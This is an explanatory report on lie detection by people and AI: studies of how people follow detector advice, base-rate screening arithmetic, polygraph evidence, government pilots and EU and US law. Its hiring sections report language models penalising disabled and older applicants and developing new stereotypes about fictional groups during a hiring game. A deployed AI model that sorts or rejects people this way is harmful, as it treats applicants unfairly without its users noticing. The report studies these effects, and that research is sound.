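The buyers chose to see the verdict, so the gap doesn't show that asking for advice makes people more obedient. It could arise simply because the group who always saw the verdict included both people who would have bought it and people who wouldn't. Suppose 31% of them would have bought it and responded as the buyers did, while the rest accused 20% of writers whatever the verdict. Then the group would accuse 40% of writers after a "lie" verdict, which matches the result.

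The buyers weren't clearly more suspicious to begin with. In a fourth group, people could request the verdict but never received it. Those who requested it accused 28% of writers, compared with 21% for those who didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. People were more likely to request the verdict if they thought the algorithm was better than an average person or than themselves. Their choice was not related to how guilty they would feel about a false accusation.

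Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that having an algorithm available may let accusers shift responsibility onto it. People's use of the algorithm was also linked to their beliefs about its accuracy, which suggests that many wanted a better answer too. The experiment tested only one low price, and a free verdict might attract more users who take it less seriously.

### Why do people overrule an accurate detector?

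The experiment in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* used a fictitious lie detector so the researchers could control its accuracy. They told 373 people that the detector was right either 54% or 89% of the time, and supplied verdicts that were correct at about that rate. Each person read ten accounts of events such as a car accident or an operation. A slider showed the detector's verdict on a scale from −50 (a confident "lie") to +50 (a confident "true"), and participants gave their own judgment on the same scale.

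People who saw the more accurate detector's verdicts reached an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.90 for the detector alone. If their judgments were normally distributed, an AUC of 0.76 would correspond to about 69% accuracy, well below the detector's 89%. People who saw the less accurate detector's verdicts reached an AUC of 0.57, which was not significantly better than the detector's 0.54.

Participants accepted the detector's "lie" verdicts less fully than its "true" verdicts. We estimate from the reported averages that when the verdict was "lie", the detector's score averaged about −25, but participants settled at around −6, barely on the "lie" side. When the verdict was "true", the detector's score averaged about +25 and participants settled at around +20.

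The study also reports that people departed further from the detector's verdict when it was more confident, especially when it labelled a statement a lie. Part of this result comes from the scale. Someone who ignored the detector and always left the slider at zero would be 5 points away from a hesitant verdict of −5 and 45 points away from a confident one of −45. The difference between "lie" and "true" verdicts is better evidence that people were reluctant to accuse. Regardless of direction, departures grew with the detector's confidence for "lie" verdicts but not significantly for "true" ones. Even this could reflect a general tendency to call statements true.

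Overconfidence may explain some of the resistance. People who thought they were better than the detector tended to depart further from its judgments (correlation 0.34). The study also suggests that people worry about the social consequences of a false accusation, although nobody faced any in this experiment and participants earned nothing extra for being right.

The same problem arose with a real classifier in an earlier experiment by Bennett Kleinberg and Bruno Verschuere, which the study describes. The classifier was right 69% of the time on its own, but accuracy fell to about chance after people adjusted or overruled its verdicts.

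### Does the timing of advice matter?

*Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2025) used clips from the British television show *Golden Balls*. Two contestants talk, then each secretly chooses to "split" or "steal" a prize that averaged more than £13,000. If both split, they share it. If only one steals, that person takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Almost all contestants say they intend to split, but 46% steal. The final choices clearly show what contestants did, though some who stole might have promised honestly and then changed their minds.

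Viewers correctly predicted 53.5% of the choices, and learning the correct answer after each clip did not improve their accuracy. An algorithm was right 65.6% of the time on contestants it had not been trained on. Predicting "split" every time would have been right about 54% of the time. The algorithm used facial expressions, voice and words, but also age, sex and the size of the prize. Age and the prize were among its most useful features, so it was partly predicting what kind of contestant steals and in what circumstances, rather than detecting lies.

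In a second experiment, 597 people watched 20 clips. Two groups saw messages that flagged the person in four of the clips as very likely or very unlikely to steal. One group saw each flag before the clip and the other saw it afterwards. Three of the four flags were correct, but participants did not know how accurate the algorithm was. A third group saw no flags, and the table shows its results for the same four clips.

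| When viewers saw the flag | Predicted chance of stealing, "very low" clips | Predicted chance of stealing, "very high" clips | Correct, "very low" clips | Correct, "very high" clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 37.4% | 43.7% | 62.7% | 40.7% |
| Before the clip | 26.7% | 64.7% | 66.6% | 60.9% |
| After the clip | 36.3% | 52.5% | 62.6% | 46.9% |

Early flags had a much larger influence than late ones. Averaged over the two kinds of flagged clip, accuracy was 52% without flags, 64% with early flags and 55% with late ones. Part of the advantage may be luck, because the early group was also about three percentage points more accurate on clips without flags. If the early group had followed every flag, it would have been right 75% of the time.

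Serra-Garcia and Gneezy attribute the difference to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. People who see a flag first may look for signs that it is right, while people who have already formed an opinion may judge the flag against it. In the early group, 71% said they had followed the algorithm or combined it with their own judgment, compared with 35% in the late group. Saving effort does not seem to explain the difference, because both groups spent about the same time on the clips.

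If early advice works by changing what people look for, a wrong flag should also mislead them more when they see it early. An investigator who sees "very likely lying" before an interview might notice only the answers that seem to confirm it. So showing advice early helps only if the advice is accurate enough.

### When do people follow advice, and when do they reject it?

People's willingness to seek advice explains some of the differences between these studies. In the experiment by von Schenk and colleagues, people who bought a mediocre classifier's verdict followed it almost every time, while most of those who saw it without asking seem to have ignored it. If an organisation makes a detector optional, the people most eager to use it may therefore repeat most of its false accusations.

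The evidence on timing is stronger, because Serra-Garcia and Gneezy randomly assigned people to see the same flags early or late. They also reviewed 13 earlier studies of algorithmic advice, mostly in other fields. Advice affected decisions in all nine studies where people received it before forming a judgment, and in none of the four where they received it afterwards. Those studies differed in many other ways, so they are weaker evidence than the experiment. Timing also can't be the only factor, since people resisted the fictitious detector even though its verdict appeared alongside each statement.

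People probably also make fewer accusations when an accusation would harm the accused. Judges who could cost a writer money accused only 19% of writers, although half of the statements were lies. Game show viewers could not hurt the contestants with their predictions, and we calculate that they predicted "steal" in about 43% of cases, close to the true rate of 46%. But a game show also invites more suspicion than a statement about someone's weekend plans, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of harm to the accused.

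People do not always soften a machine's harsh judgments. *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which expert reviewers were more likely to accept wrongly harsh decisions if they believed an AI, rather than a person, had made them. This may be because giving a low grade doesn't require a teacher to call anyone dishonest.

Researchers could separate these explanations by giving people the same detector and randomly varying when its verdict appears, whether people have to ask for it and how much an accusation harms the accused. They should also vary the detector's accuracy, because a review process that corrects a poor detector's mistakes may also discard a good detector's correct verdicts. Until such studies are done, an organisation that relies on human review needs to test the software and its reviewers together, because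 the software's accuracy alone is a poor guide to the decisions reviewers will reach with it.

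## What do the error rates mean when many people are screened?

When few of the people screened are lying, most of the people a fairly accurate detector flags will be honest. Suppose an organisation screens 10,000 people, 1% of whom lie, with a test that has 75% sensitivity and 75% specificity, close to the average accuracy of text classifiers. The test flags 75 of the 100 liars. It also flags a quarter of the 9,900 honest people, or 2,475, so only about 3% of the people it flags are lying.

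| Share who lie | Liars flagged | Honest people flagged | Flagged people who are lying | Passed people who are lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75 | 2,475 | 3% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 750 | 2,250 | 25% | 4% |
| 50% | 3,750 | 1,250 | 75% | 25% |

The test is equally accurate in every row, so a flag always multiplies the odds that someone is lying by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which here is 0.75 / 0.25, or 3. If the odds start at 1 to 99, a flag raises them only to 3 to 99.

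For half the flags to be right at a base rate of 1%, the test could flag no more than 75 honest people, which would require a specificity of about 99.2%. Even a test that caught every liar would need a specificity of about 99%. Improving sensitivity alone hardly helps. If the test caught all 100 liars but still flagged a quarter of the honest people, 4% of its flags would be right.

### The 2003 polygraph calculation

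The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a scientific review for the US government, applied the same reasoning to an imaginary workforce of 10,000 people, 10 of them spies. The calculation assumed an AUC of 0.90, which the Council considered better than polygraphs could achieve in real screening.

| Threshold | Spies caught | Spies missed | Loyal employees flagged |
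|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 |
| Set to avoid false alarms | 2 | 8 | 39 |

With the second threshold, the test gives the right verdict on 99.5% of employees. Passing everyone without a test would be right for 99.9%.

The same test looks much better in a criminal investigation. The National Research Council calculated that if half of 10,000 suspects were guilty, between 83% and 98% of those who failed would be guilty, depending on the threshold. The Council therefore warned against assuming that a technique that works on suspects is suitable for screening employees. It found that the proportion of liars among those tested affects the number of false alarms per liar caught far more than the threshold or the test's accuracy does.

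The same arithmetic applies to newer software. Pfründer and colleagues' text classifier had an AUC of 0.86. Assuming its scores are normally distributed with the same spread for liars and truth-tellers, we calculate that a threshold low enough to catch eight of the ten spies would also flag about 2,500 loyal employees.

The review *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019) concluded that polygraph research had improved little and that the Council's conclusions still stood. Polygraph supporters claim at least 90% accuracy. But even if sensitivity and specificity were both 90%, 99 out of 100 people in the imaginary workforce who failed the test would be loyal.

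False alarms on this scale can do a lot of damage. Mother Jones' *Lie Detector Roulette* (2002) cites Senate testimony that an estimated 400,000 US workers a year were harmed by wrongly failing polygraphs before Congress restricted their use. This estimate must be rough because employers rarely knew who had told the truth.

### Does a second test help?

In medicine, doctors often follow an imperfect screening test with a more accurate one. The National Research Council pointed out that the polygraph has no such follow-up test, and recommended that a failed screening test lead at most to a detailed investigation, never directly to action against the employee.

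A second test of the same quality would help if its errors were independent, meaning that an honest person who failed the first test was no more likely than other honest people to fail the second, and likewise for liars. Here is what would happen to the original 10,000 people if the organisation kept retesting those who failed:

| Independent tests failed | Liars | Honest people | Share who are lying |
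|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 2,475 | 3% |
| 2 | 56 | 619 | 8% |
| 3 | 42 | 155 | 21% |
| 4 | 32 | 39 | 45% |
| 5 | 24 | 10 | 71% |

It takes five tests before most of the people who have failed every test are liars, and by then 76 of the 100 liars have passed at least one and been cleared.

Repeating the same test adds much less, because many of its errors are systematic. Some people's skin responds often even when nothing has happened, and this tendency is moderately stable over time. In research described by the National Research Council, innocent people with more of these spontaneous responses were more often misjudged as deceptive, although a later study with a different kind of test found no such link. A text classifier can also repeatedly misjudge an honest person whose normal writing resembles the lies in its training data.

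Suppose that 90% of the liars and 70% of the honest people who failed once would fail the same test again. After a second round, 68 liars and 1,733 honest people would have failed twice, raising the share of liars only from 3% to about 4%. Liars who pass may also keep passing. The psychologist David Lykken, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, argued that polygraphs had protected spies because colleagues stopped suspecting anyone who had passed.

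A different AI model may not give an independent opinion either. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten language models choose between pairs of invented job applicants. They compared each model's base version with its post-trained version, which the developer had trained further to make it more useful. The share of applicants rejected by all ten models was 5.6% for the base versions and 17.3% for the post-trained versions. If each model had rejected half the applicants at random, all ten would have rejected only about 0.1% of them.

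Several good judges should reject the same weak applicant, so agreement isn't necessarily a sign of error. Bone and colleagues think much of the agreement came from applicants' skills, degrees and similar qualifications. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, which is more informative than agreement alone.

### Are the errors equal across groups?

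If a test flags 30% of one group and 20% of another, the first group may contain more liars, or the test may wrongly flag honest people in that group more often. A difference in flag rates or average scores therefore doesn't by itself show a difference in error rates. To measure error, researchers need to know who was honest, then compare how often the test flags honest people and misses lies in each group.

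The evidence on race and the polygraph is mixed. The National Research Council describes 1,141 examinations from government training classes. In these, false alarms were significantly more common among 81 honest Black people than among 320 honest white people. But no research report on these data was available, and a later set of 375 examinations showed no reliable racial difference in accuracy. Most studies found no difference between men and women.

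Many such studies are too small to rule out serious differences between groups. We calculate that researchers would need about 330 honest people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between false-alarm rates of 25% and 35%. The Miami experiment, which found accuracy gaps by sex and race, had only 80 speakers in total.

Lykken reported that Bedouin people responded much less strongly to the polygraph than Israeli Jews did. A weaker average response doesn't by itself imply more errors, since a common form of the test compares each person's responses to different questions. The only study of ethnicity that the Council found, also on Bedouin groups, was too poorly reported to interpret.

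In the Columbia interviews, native Chinese speakers reached a higher maximum pitch when lying in English, but native English speakers did not. A detector that used pitch the same way for everyone could therefore make more errors with one group, although we can't infer how many more from the difference in pitch.

Dialect, disability and neurodivergence, such as autism, raise similar concerns. A system trained mostly on people who speak clearly and make eye contact might flag honest people who don't. This is plausible, but only measured error rates could show how much harm it does. The National Research Council concluded that the evidence gave no confidence that polygraph accuracy was stable across social groups or psychological and medical conditions.

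Research on hiring and trait scores has mostly measured differences in outcome, like the gender gap in Gemini's scores from group exercises. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) found that language models favoured female and Black candidates and penalised disabled ones. The effects were small in base models, which are trained only on ordinary text, and much larger in post-trained models, which are further trained to follow instructions and human preferences. Bone and colleagues found that post-trained models were 3.6% less likely than base models to call back older applicants. They changed only the name and graduation date on a profile, so skills and experience can't explain the result. But the applicants were invented, so nobody can check who would have done the job better, and the experiment can't provide error rates for each group.

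A test can have the same error rates in two groups and still be wrong more often about the people it flags in one of them. If 10% of one group and 1% of another are lying, and the test has 75% sensitivity and specificity in both, 25% of the people it flags in the first group will be lying, compared with about 3% in the second.

### New stereotypes from a hiring game

A model can also develop a bias after an organisation starts using it. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, had language models play a hiring game that psychologists had designed for people. In each of 40 rounds, one person from each of four fictional groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki, applied for a job. The model hired one of them and then learned whether the hire had succeeded. Every applicant had a 90% chance of success, whatever the group or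 job.

If the first Tufa doctor succeeds, choosing another seems sensible. The model then gets no evidence about how an Aima doctor would have done, so it keeps choosing Tufa doctors. Wu and colleagues measured the result with an index that is 0 if each group is spread evenly across four types of job and 2 if each group gets only one type.

| Who made the hires | Average index |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
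| People | 0.84 |
| Leading language models at the time | 1.39 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

Newer and larger models sorted the groups more strongly than their predecessors. The pairings of groups and jobs varied a lot between games, which suggests that the models learned most of them during play rather than starting with beliefs about the names. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026) reports on the version published in 2026, which covers 15 models.

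An employer who looked only at how many hires succeeded would not notice this bias. Since all applicants were equally good, a model that gave every doctor's job to the Tufa would average 36 successes in 40 rounds, the same as a model that chose at random. Testing the model for bias before the first hire would not reveal it either.

The effect may be weaker when a model knows more about each person. In a similar game about resettling refugees, adding age and education reduced the sorting by ethnic group in most models, though some still relied on ethnicity. In the original game, asking models to be fair only sometimes worked. A bonus for variety worked much better, bringing almost all of them below the index for random assignment. Wu and colleagues warn that if groups differ in their chances of success, for example because of education, rewarding variety can reduce the number of successful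 hires.

### Is human screening any better?

The main defence of automated screening is that people also make mistakes, often more of them. At the average rates in Bond and DePaulo's data, human judges screening the same 10,000 people would catch 47 liars and wrongly flag 3,861 honest people. The test with 75% sensitivity and specificity would catch more liars and wrongly flag fewer honest people. Software can also apply the same rule to everyone, which makes its errors easier to study and correct than those of many interviewers.

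But consistency doesn't remove bias. A model trained to recognise criminals from ID photographs learns from labels and photographs that people produced, yet the researchers who trained one said it was "free of any biases of subjective judgments of human observers", a claim Andrews and colleagues quote in their critique.

Inconsistent human judgments can protect job applicants, because someone whom one employer rejects unfairly can apply to another. Bone and colleagues cite a large US experiment in which employers were 2.1% less likely to call back Black applicants than white ones, but the gap varied widely between employers. If every employer uses similar models, they may all reject the same person.

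To find out whether a proposed screening process is better than its existing one, an organisation could randomly assign people to one or the other, including any human review. It would then need to establish who lied without using either process's verdict, and compare false alarms and missed liars in each group. The comparison should also include a group that is not screened. The National Research Council points out that a test that beats guessing can still do more harm than good, because an organisation loses good employees to false alarms and a pass can create a false sense of security.

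### Why is accuracy in real use so rarely known?

Organisations investigate some of the people who fail a test but rarely check those who pass, so they don't know how many liars they missed. A random check of those who pass would have to be large. In the first example, only 25 of the 7,450 people who pass are lying, so investigating 300 of them would uncover one liar on average.

Researchers often rely on confessions instead, but the test itself affects who confesses. Police press harder when a suspect fails, and suspects who believe in the machine may give up. The National Research Council illustrates this with 300 guilty suspects, 200 of whom fail a polygraph. If 30% of those who fail confess, compared with 10% of those who pass, there are 60 confessions from suspects who failed and 10 from suspects who passed. A study of cases confirmed by confession would conclude that the polygraph catches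 60 out of 70 guilty people, or 86%, when it catches 200 out of 300, or 67%.

AI detectors could benefit from the same circular evidence if investigators question people harder after software flags them.

Researchers can also inflate reported accuracy by excluding inconvenient cases. In three US Department of Defense studies of a screening polygraph, when honest people failed the test, examiners questioned them to find innocent explanations for their reactions. The researchers then removed some of these people from the results, but did not similarly look for reasons to remove liars the test had caught.

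The Council found only seven field studies that met its minimum standards, all of them about specific incidents. The one study from a real screening programme, which tested applicants for airport security jobs, did not meet them. Federal agencies did not collect data in a form that would show how accurate their own screening was.

Better field tests are possible, though expensive. The Council suggested sending trained actors, some with something to hide, through real screening. It also suggested keeping test results sealed until investigators had established the truth by other means. Withholding results should be easier with software that analyses text or video, because an organisation can run it on ordinary interviews without showing anyone the scores.

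## Where are these systems used, and what does the law allow?

Governments have studied and piloted AI lie detectors far more often than they have adopted them for routine use. Some commercial products have moved beyond pilots, including an eye-tracking test for deception and software that scores job applicants. The law differs by place and purpose, so the same tool can be illegal in a job interview but legal at a border.

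### Borders and airports

iBorderCtrl was an EU research project that ran from 2016 to 2019 with about €4.5 million of public money. Under the plan, travellers would upload their documents before a trip and answer questions from an animated border guard through a webcam. A component called Silent Talker, which came from Manchester Metropolitan University, searched for combinations of tiny face and eye movements that its developers associated with lying. Its output fed into a risk score that human guards could use to decide whom to question further.

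The project reached the pilot stage, with volunteers in Hungary, Greece and Latvia, but did not lead to routine use. The developers reported about 75% accuracy in an early test on about 30 people who told staged truths and lies. A journalist who tried the system in 2019 answered 16 questions honestly, and the system classified four of her answers as false. One person's result is weak evidence, but the developers' test was also small, and its participants had little to lose. Patrick Breyer, then a member of the European Parliament, sued to see the project's legal and ethical assessments. An EU court gave him only partial access in 2021, and he lost his appeal in 2023.

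The US airport programme was in routine use for years, but it relied on human judgment rather than software. In the 2000s the Transportation Security Administration began training officers to watch passengers for signs of stress, fear and deception. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported in 2010 that officers had sent about 152,000 passengers for extra screening over four years. Police arrested 1,083 of them, or 0.7%, most often over their immigration status.

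A later study for the government found that the officers picked out high-risk passengers more often than random selection would, but the auditors criticised the study's design. In 2013, after the programme had cost about $900 million, the auditors recommended limiting its funding because they found too little evidence that behaviour could reveal a threat. The agency later abolished the job of behaviour detection officer and moved the staff to ordinary screening.

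### EyeDetect and automated interviews

EyeDetect, made by the Utah company Converus, records a person's pupils and eye movements while they answer questions on a screen, and an algorithm turns the recording into a credibility score. The Intercept reports that, according to Converus, US police agencies have used it to screen job applicants, and companies in Latin America have used it to check compliance and prevent theft. Counselling services have also used it on unfaithful spouses. These customers bought the system and apparently used it routinely, although the evidence for this comes mainly from Converus. The company claims 90% accuracy for a newer version that adds measures such as heart rate.

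The US federal government has used EyeDetect only in research and trials. Biometric Update's *Eye-movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon’s vetting modernization* traces the project through budget documents. By 2022 the Defense Intelligence Agency had tested the method on staff in specialised training, with mixed results. The Pentagon then commissioned Oak Ridge National Laboratory to build an algorithm that the government would own. Congress added $3 million in the 2023 budget, and two universities took on field trials, including one with questions relevant to the Texas-Mexico border.

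Federal rules are the main obstacle to wider use. Russ Warner of Converus told The Intercept that two directives allow federal agencies to use only the polygraph for this purpose, so the company has lobbied for a change. Biometric Update reports that the rules on security clearances do not authorise anyone to use eye-movement scores as evidence. The 2026 budget documents still mention EyeDetect but list no new money for it.

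Automated job interviews are an established commercial product. HireVue, for example, no longer analyses applicants' faces but still scores their language. Most of this software rates qualities like teamwork or dependability and does not claim to catch lies, but a question about integrity can make the difference between the two unclear, as a lawsuit against the pharmacy chain CVS showed.

### The Pentagon's Polygraph Next

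The US Department of Defense wants to spend $30.3 million over five years on a programme called Polygraph Next, or Polygraph+. The request comes from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which runs background checks for the federal government. The agency asked for $6.42 million in 2027 and between $5.65 million and $6.45 million in each of the next four years (Stanciuc, 2026, *Pentagon seeks $30.3m for an AI lie detector to vet its staff*).

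Part of the money is for "standoff sensing", which means taking physical readings without attaching anything to the person. The plan also includes machine-learning software to score the readings and help examiners decide. The agency would use these tools to vet staff and to look for insider threats, such as employees who leak secrets.

The Pentagon already has prototype credibility assessment tools. In 2023 its Defense Innovation Unit chose two companies to build them. Presage Technologies says it can measure heart and breathing rates with ordinary cameras, while Altec Research's device tracks head movement, facial temperature and skin pore activity. Potomac Officers Club's *DIU Developing Enhanced Credibility Assessment Tool* reports that universities in the project will evaluate the prototypes. In its call for proposals, quoted by DefenseScoop, the unit asked for automated scoring "in lieu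 of" human scoring.

Automated scoring could remove disagreements between examiners over how to read the same chart, but it would not solve the problem that honest people also react to an accusation.

The published accounts describe research and prototypes, not routine use. The Pentagon routinely uses conventional polygraphs and has relied on them more under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, says about 50 officers on the Joint Staff took polygraph tests after news coverage of depleted US weapons stockpiles.

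Earlier plans went beyond bodily signals. *Has the Pentagon given up on AI polygraph analysis of trustworthiness?* (Sternstein, 2026) reports, from declassified slides and official statements, that as of July 2026 the Pentagon was preparing AI tools to estimate trustworthiness from text, voices and faces. Researchers at the RAND Corporation had also tried machine learning on simulated background interviews. One of them, Marek Posard, said in ASIS International's *Sweet Little Lies* that such tools can work in a controlled environment but should be tested more in the field.

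On September 30, 2026, after Sternstein asked about criticism of the plans, DCSA said its active research did not use generative AI or large language models. It also ruled out facial action coding, microexpressions and vocal analysis for the current effort, but said it would keep monitoring such technologies.

DCSA's statement is compatible with many uses of AI. It is consistent with the budget request, because a model that scores pulse and breathing is machine learning but not a language model. DCSA also did not address the models that, according to the slides, researchers had been developing to find "deceptive speech" in spoken and written language. A small text classifier would fit that description without being a chatbot or analysing anyone's voice.

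Congress had not decided on the request by early December 2026. In mid-November the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) was still a draft awaiting discussion. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), dated December 8, would extend temporary government funding from December 11 to March 19, 2027. Temporary funding usually excludes new programmes, so Polygraph Next may have to wait for the full budget.

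DCSA's choices could spread to other agencies. DCSA says its credibility assessment centre oversees 30 federal polygraph programmes and helps to validate new tools.

### What does the EU AI Act ban?

The EU's AI Act bans a few uses and sets conditions for a longer list classified as high-risk. The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that took effect on July 27, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. The table combines the Act's provisions with dates from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

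| Provision | What it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(f), ban | Inferring emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons | February 2, 2025 |
| Article 5(1)(d), ban | Predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits | February 2, 2025 |
| Article 50(3), notice | Telling people that an emotion recognition system is analysing them, with exceptions for fighting crime | August 2, 2026 |
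| Annex III, high-risk | Emotion recognition that the Act does not ban | December 2, 2027 |
| Annex III, high-risk | Selecting and evaluating job applicants, and decisions on promotion or dismissal | December 2, 2027 |
| Annex III, high-risk | "Polygraphs or similar tools" for police, migration and border authorities | December 2, 2027 |

The high-risk rules in the table were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The EU postponed them partly because the technical standards were late, and only one of those standards had appeared by October. Public authorities may have even longer, until August 2, 2030, which datalawgy, in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, gives as the final deadline for high-risk systems intended for their use.

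The ban on emotion recognition covers job applicants as well as existing staff. *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*, the law firm CMS's summary of official guidance from 2025, lists emotion recognition during recruitment and student admissions tests among the banned uses. The ban does not extend to borders, so a revived iBorderCtrl would be a high-risk system, which border authorities could use if it met the conditions for such systems and if other EU and national laws allowed it.

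The ban on predicting crime depends on the word "solely". Police may not use software that labels someone a likely thief based only on a personality score. They may use software to support a human assessment of a person's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime.

Providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, check their data, keep records, allow for human oversight and state how accurate the system is. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* explains that under the draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system counts as high-risk, so employers can't avoid these rules by having a person make the final decision. But for hiring software and polygraph-like tools, the Act generally lets providers assess their own compliance without an outside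 examiner.

### Does the emotion rule cover a lie detector that reads only text?

The EU AI Act's ban on emotion recognition in workplaces probably does not cover systems that analyse only the words a person writes. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data about a person's physical or behavioural characteristics, such as their face or voice. CMS reports that the official guidance places systems that infer emotions from written text outside the ban. However, HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports that the ban includes inferring emotions from keystrokes, so it would cover a program that inferred anxiety from the rhythm of someone's typing.

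It is less clear whether the ban covers lie detectors that do use biometric data, because lying is not an emotion, and neither is mental effort, which EyeDetect is supposed to measure. The definition of an emotion recognition system includes intentions, which could cover an intent to deceive, but the ban itself mentions only emotions. A system that infers fear from an applicant's face and then concludes that the applicant is lying clearly falls under the ban. A court might have to decide whether the ban also covers a system that infers lying directly from eye movements.

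A text-only detector is outside the ban but still subject to the rest of the law. If an employer uses it to evaluate applicants, the high-risk rules for hiring will apply from December 2027, whatever data it analyses. A detector for police or border guards may count as a tool similar to a polygraph, although the Act doesn't define that phrase. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that a system outside the bans may still break other laws, such as the EU's data protection regulation.

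### US federal and state law

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers in the United States from asking staff or applicants to take a lie detector test, or from using the results. It defines a lie detector broadly, as a polygraph, voice stress analyser or similar device used to judge a person's honesty. Converus's EyeDetect seems to fit this definition. The law exempts federal, state and local government employers, which helps to explain why the company's American customers include police agencies.

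The law also has narrow exceptions for private employers, which cover only the polygraph. Some security firms and drug companies may give applicants a polygraph test. Any other private employer may ask an employee to take the test while investigating a specific loss, such as a theft, if the employee had access to the property and the employer reasonably suspects the employee was involved.

Text-only software may fall outside this law too. The Department of Labor's regulations exclude written and oral honesty tests, "machine-scored or otherwise". The department had questionnaires in mind, so it is unclear whether the exclusion covers a language model that judges whether an applicant's account of a previous job is true. Software that looks for stress in the applicant's voice is much closer to the devices named in the law.

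Some states go further. Massachusetts law counts a written examination as a lie detector test if an examiner uses the results to detect deception or assess honesty. Employers there must also state on job applications that lie detector tests are illegal.

Brendan Baker relied on the Massachusetts law when he sued CVS over a HireVue video interview he had taken in 2021. He argued that the interview, which included questions about integrity and used AI to analyse his answers, amounted to a lie detector test. He also argued that CVS had not given him the required notice. In February 2024 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case. The two sides settled later that year, so the court never ruled on whether the interview was a lie detector test.

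Other state laws deal directly with video interviews but focus on consent. Since 2020, Illinois has required employers who use AI to analyse recorded interviews to tell applicants beforehand, explain how the AI works and what it evaluates, and get their consent. Applicants can also have the recording deleted. Maryland requires a signed waiver before an employer uses facial recognition to create a template of an applicant's face during an interview. Neither law requires evidence that the scores are valid, so an employer can comply while using a system that doesn't work.

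### Ban, validate or limit?

The case for a ban is that a bodily reaction is weak evidence of lying. The psychologist Ewout Meijer told The Intercept that scientists have been able to measure emotions for decades, and that the problem is inferring from them whether someone is lying. If he is right, better sensors won't solve it. Sophie van der Zee, who worked on the motion-capture study of liars, told MIT Technology Review that people who know how a lie detector works can beat it. Travellers at a border can't easily decline a test, and the psychologist Leonard Saxe pointed out that they may be turned away or imprisoned, and that almost anyone would find such a test stressful.

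Warner replied that if bodily changes had no correlation with lying, nobody could use them to tell liars from honest people. He is right that weak signals can exist, and some of the controlled studies found them. The argument for a ban is therefore stronger when it is based on the harm errors cause than on a claim that the signals are unrelated to lying.

Others would allow these tools once someone has shown that they work. Meijer says that in medicine public funding follows clinical trials, and finds it strange that in security anyone who claims to have a working lie detector can win a government contract. Even a member of Converus's advisory board said in 2020 that he would be reluctant to use EyeDetect in the field until other researchers had replicated the results, which came mostly from one laboratory.

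Warner responds that the company compared the eye responses of more than 300 people in laboratory and field settings and found no significant difference. But similar eye responses do not establish similar accuracy, which researchers can measure only if they know who was lying. The EU's high-risk rules come closest to legally requiring validation, but a provider that assesses its own product could report its accuracy on staged lies without testing it on real ones.

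A third position is that investigators may use a score as a lead but not as proof. Meijer and Saxe both said that the mere threat of a polygraph can prompt confessions and deter dishonest applicants. Marion Oswald, a law professor, fears that new lie detectors will serve mainly to create this psychological effect.

Limits on use are hard to maintain in practice. An opinion article in Defense One (2025) describes agencies that halted security clearances after a polygraph examiner noted strong reactions, even though the result was officially not conclusive and nobody documented anything disqualifying.

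The 1988 US law is a stricter model. A private employer must have a reasonable suspicion of an employee before testing them over a specific loss, and cannot dismiss them on the result alone. Requiring suspicion also makes a failed test more likely to be right, because it raises the share of people tested who are lying.
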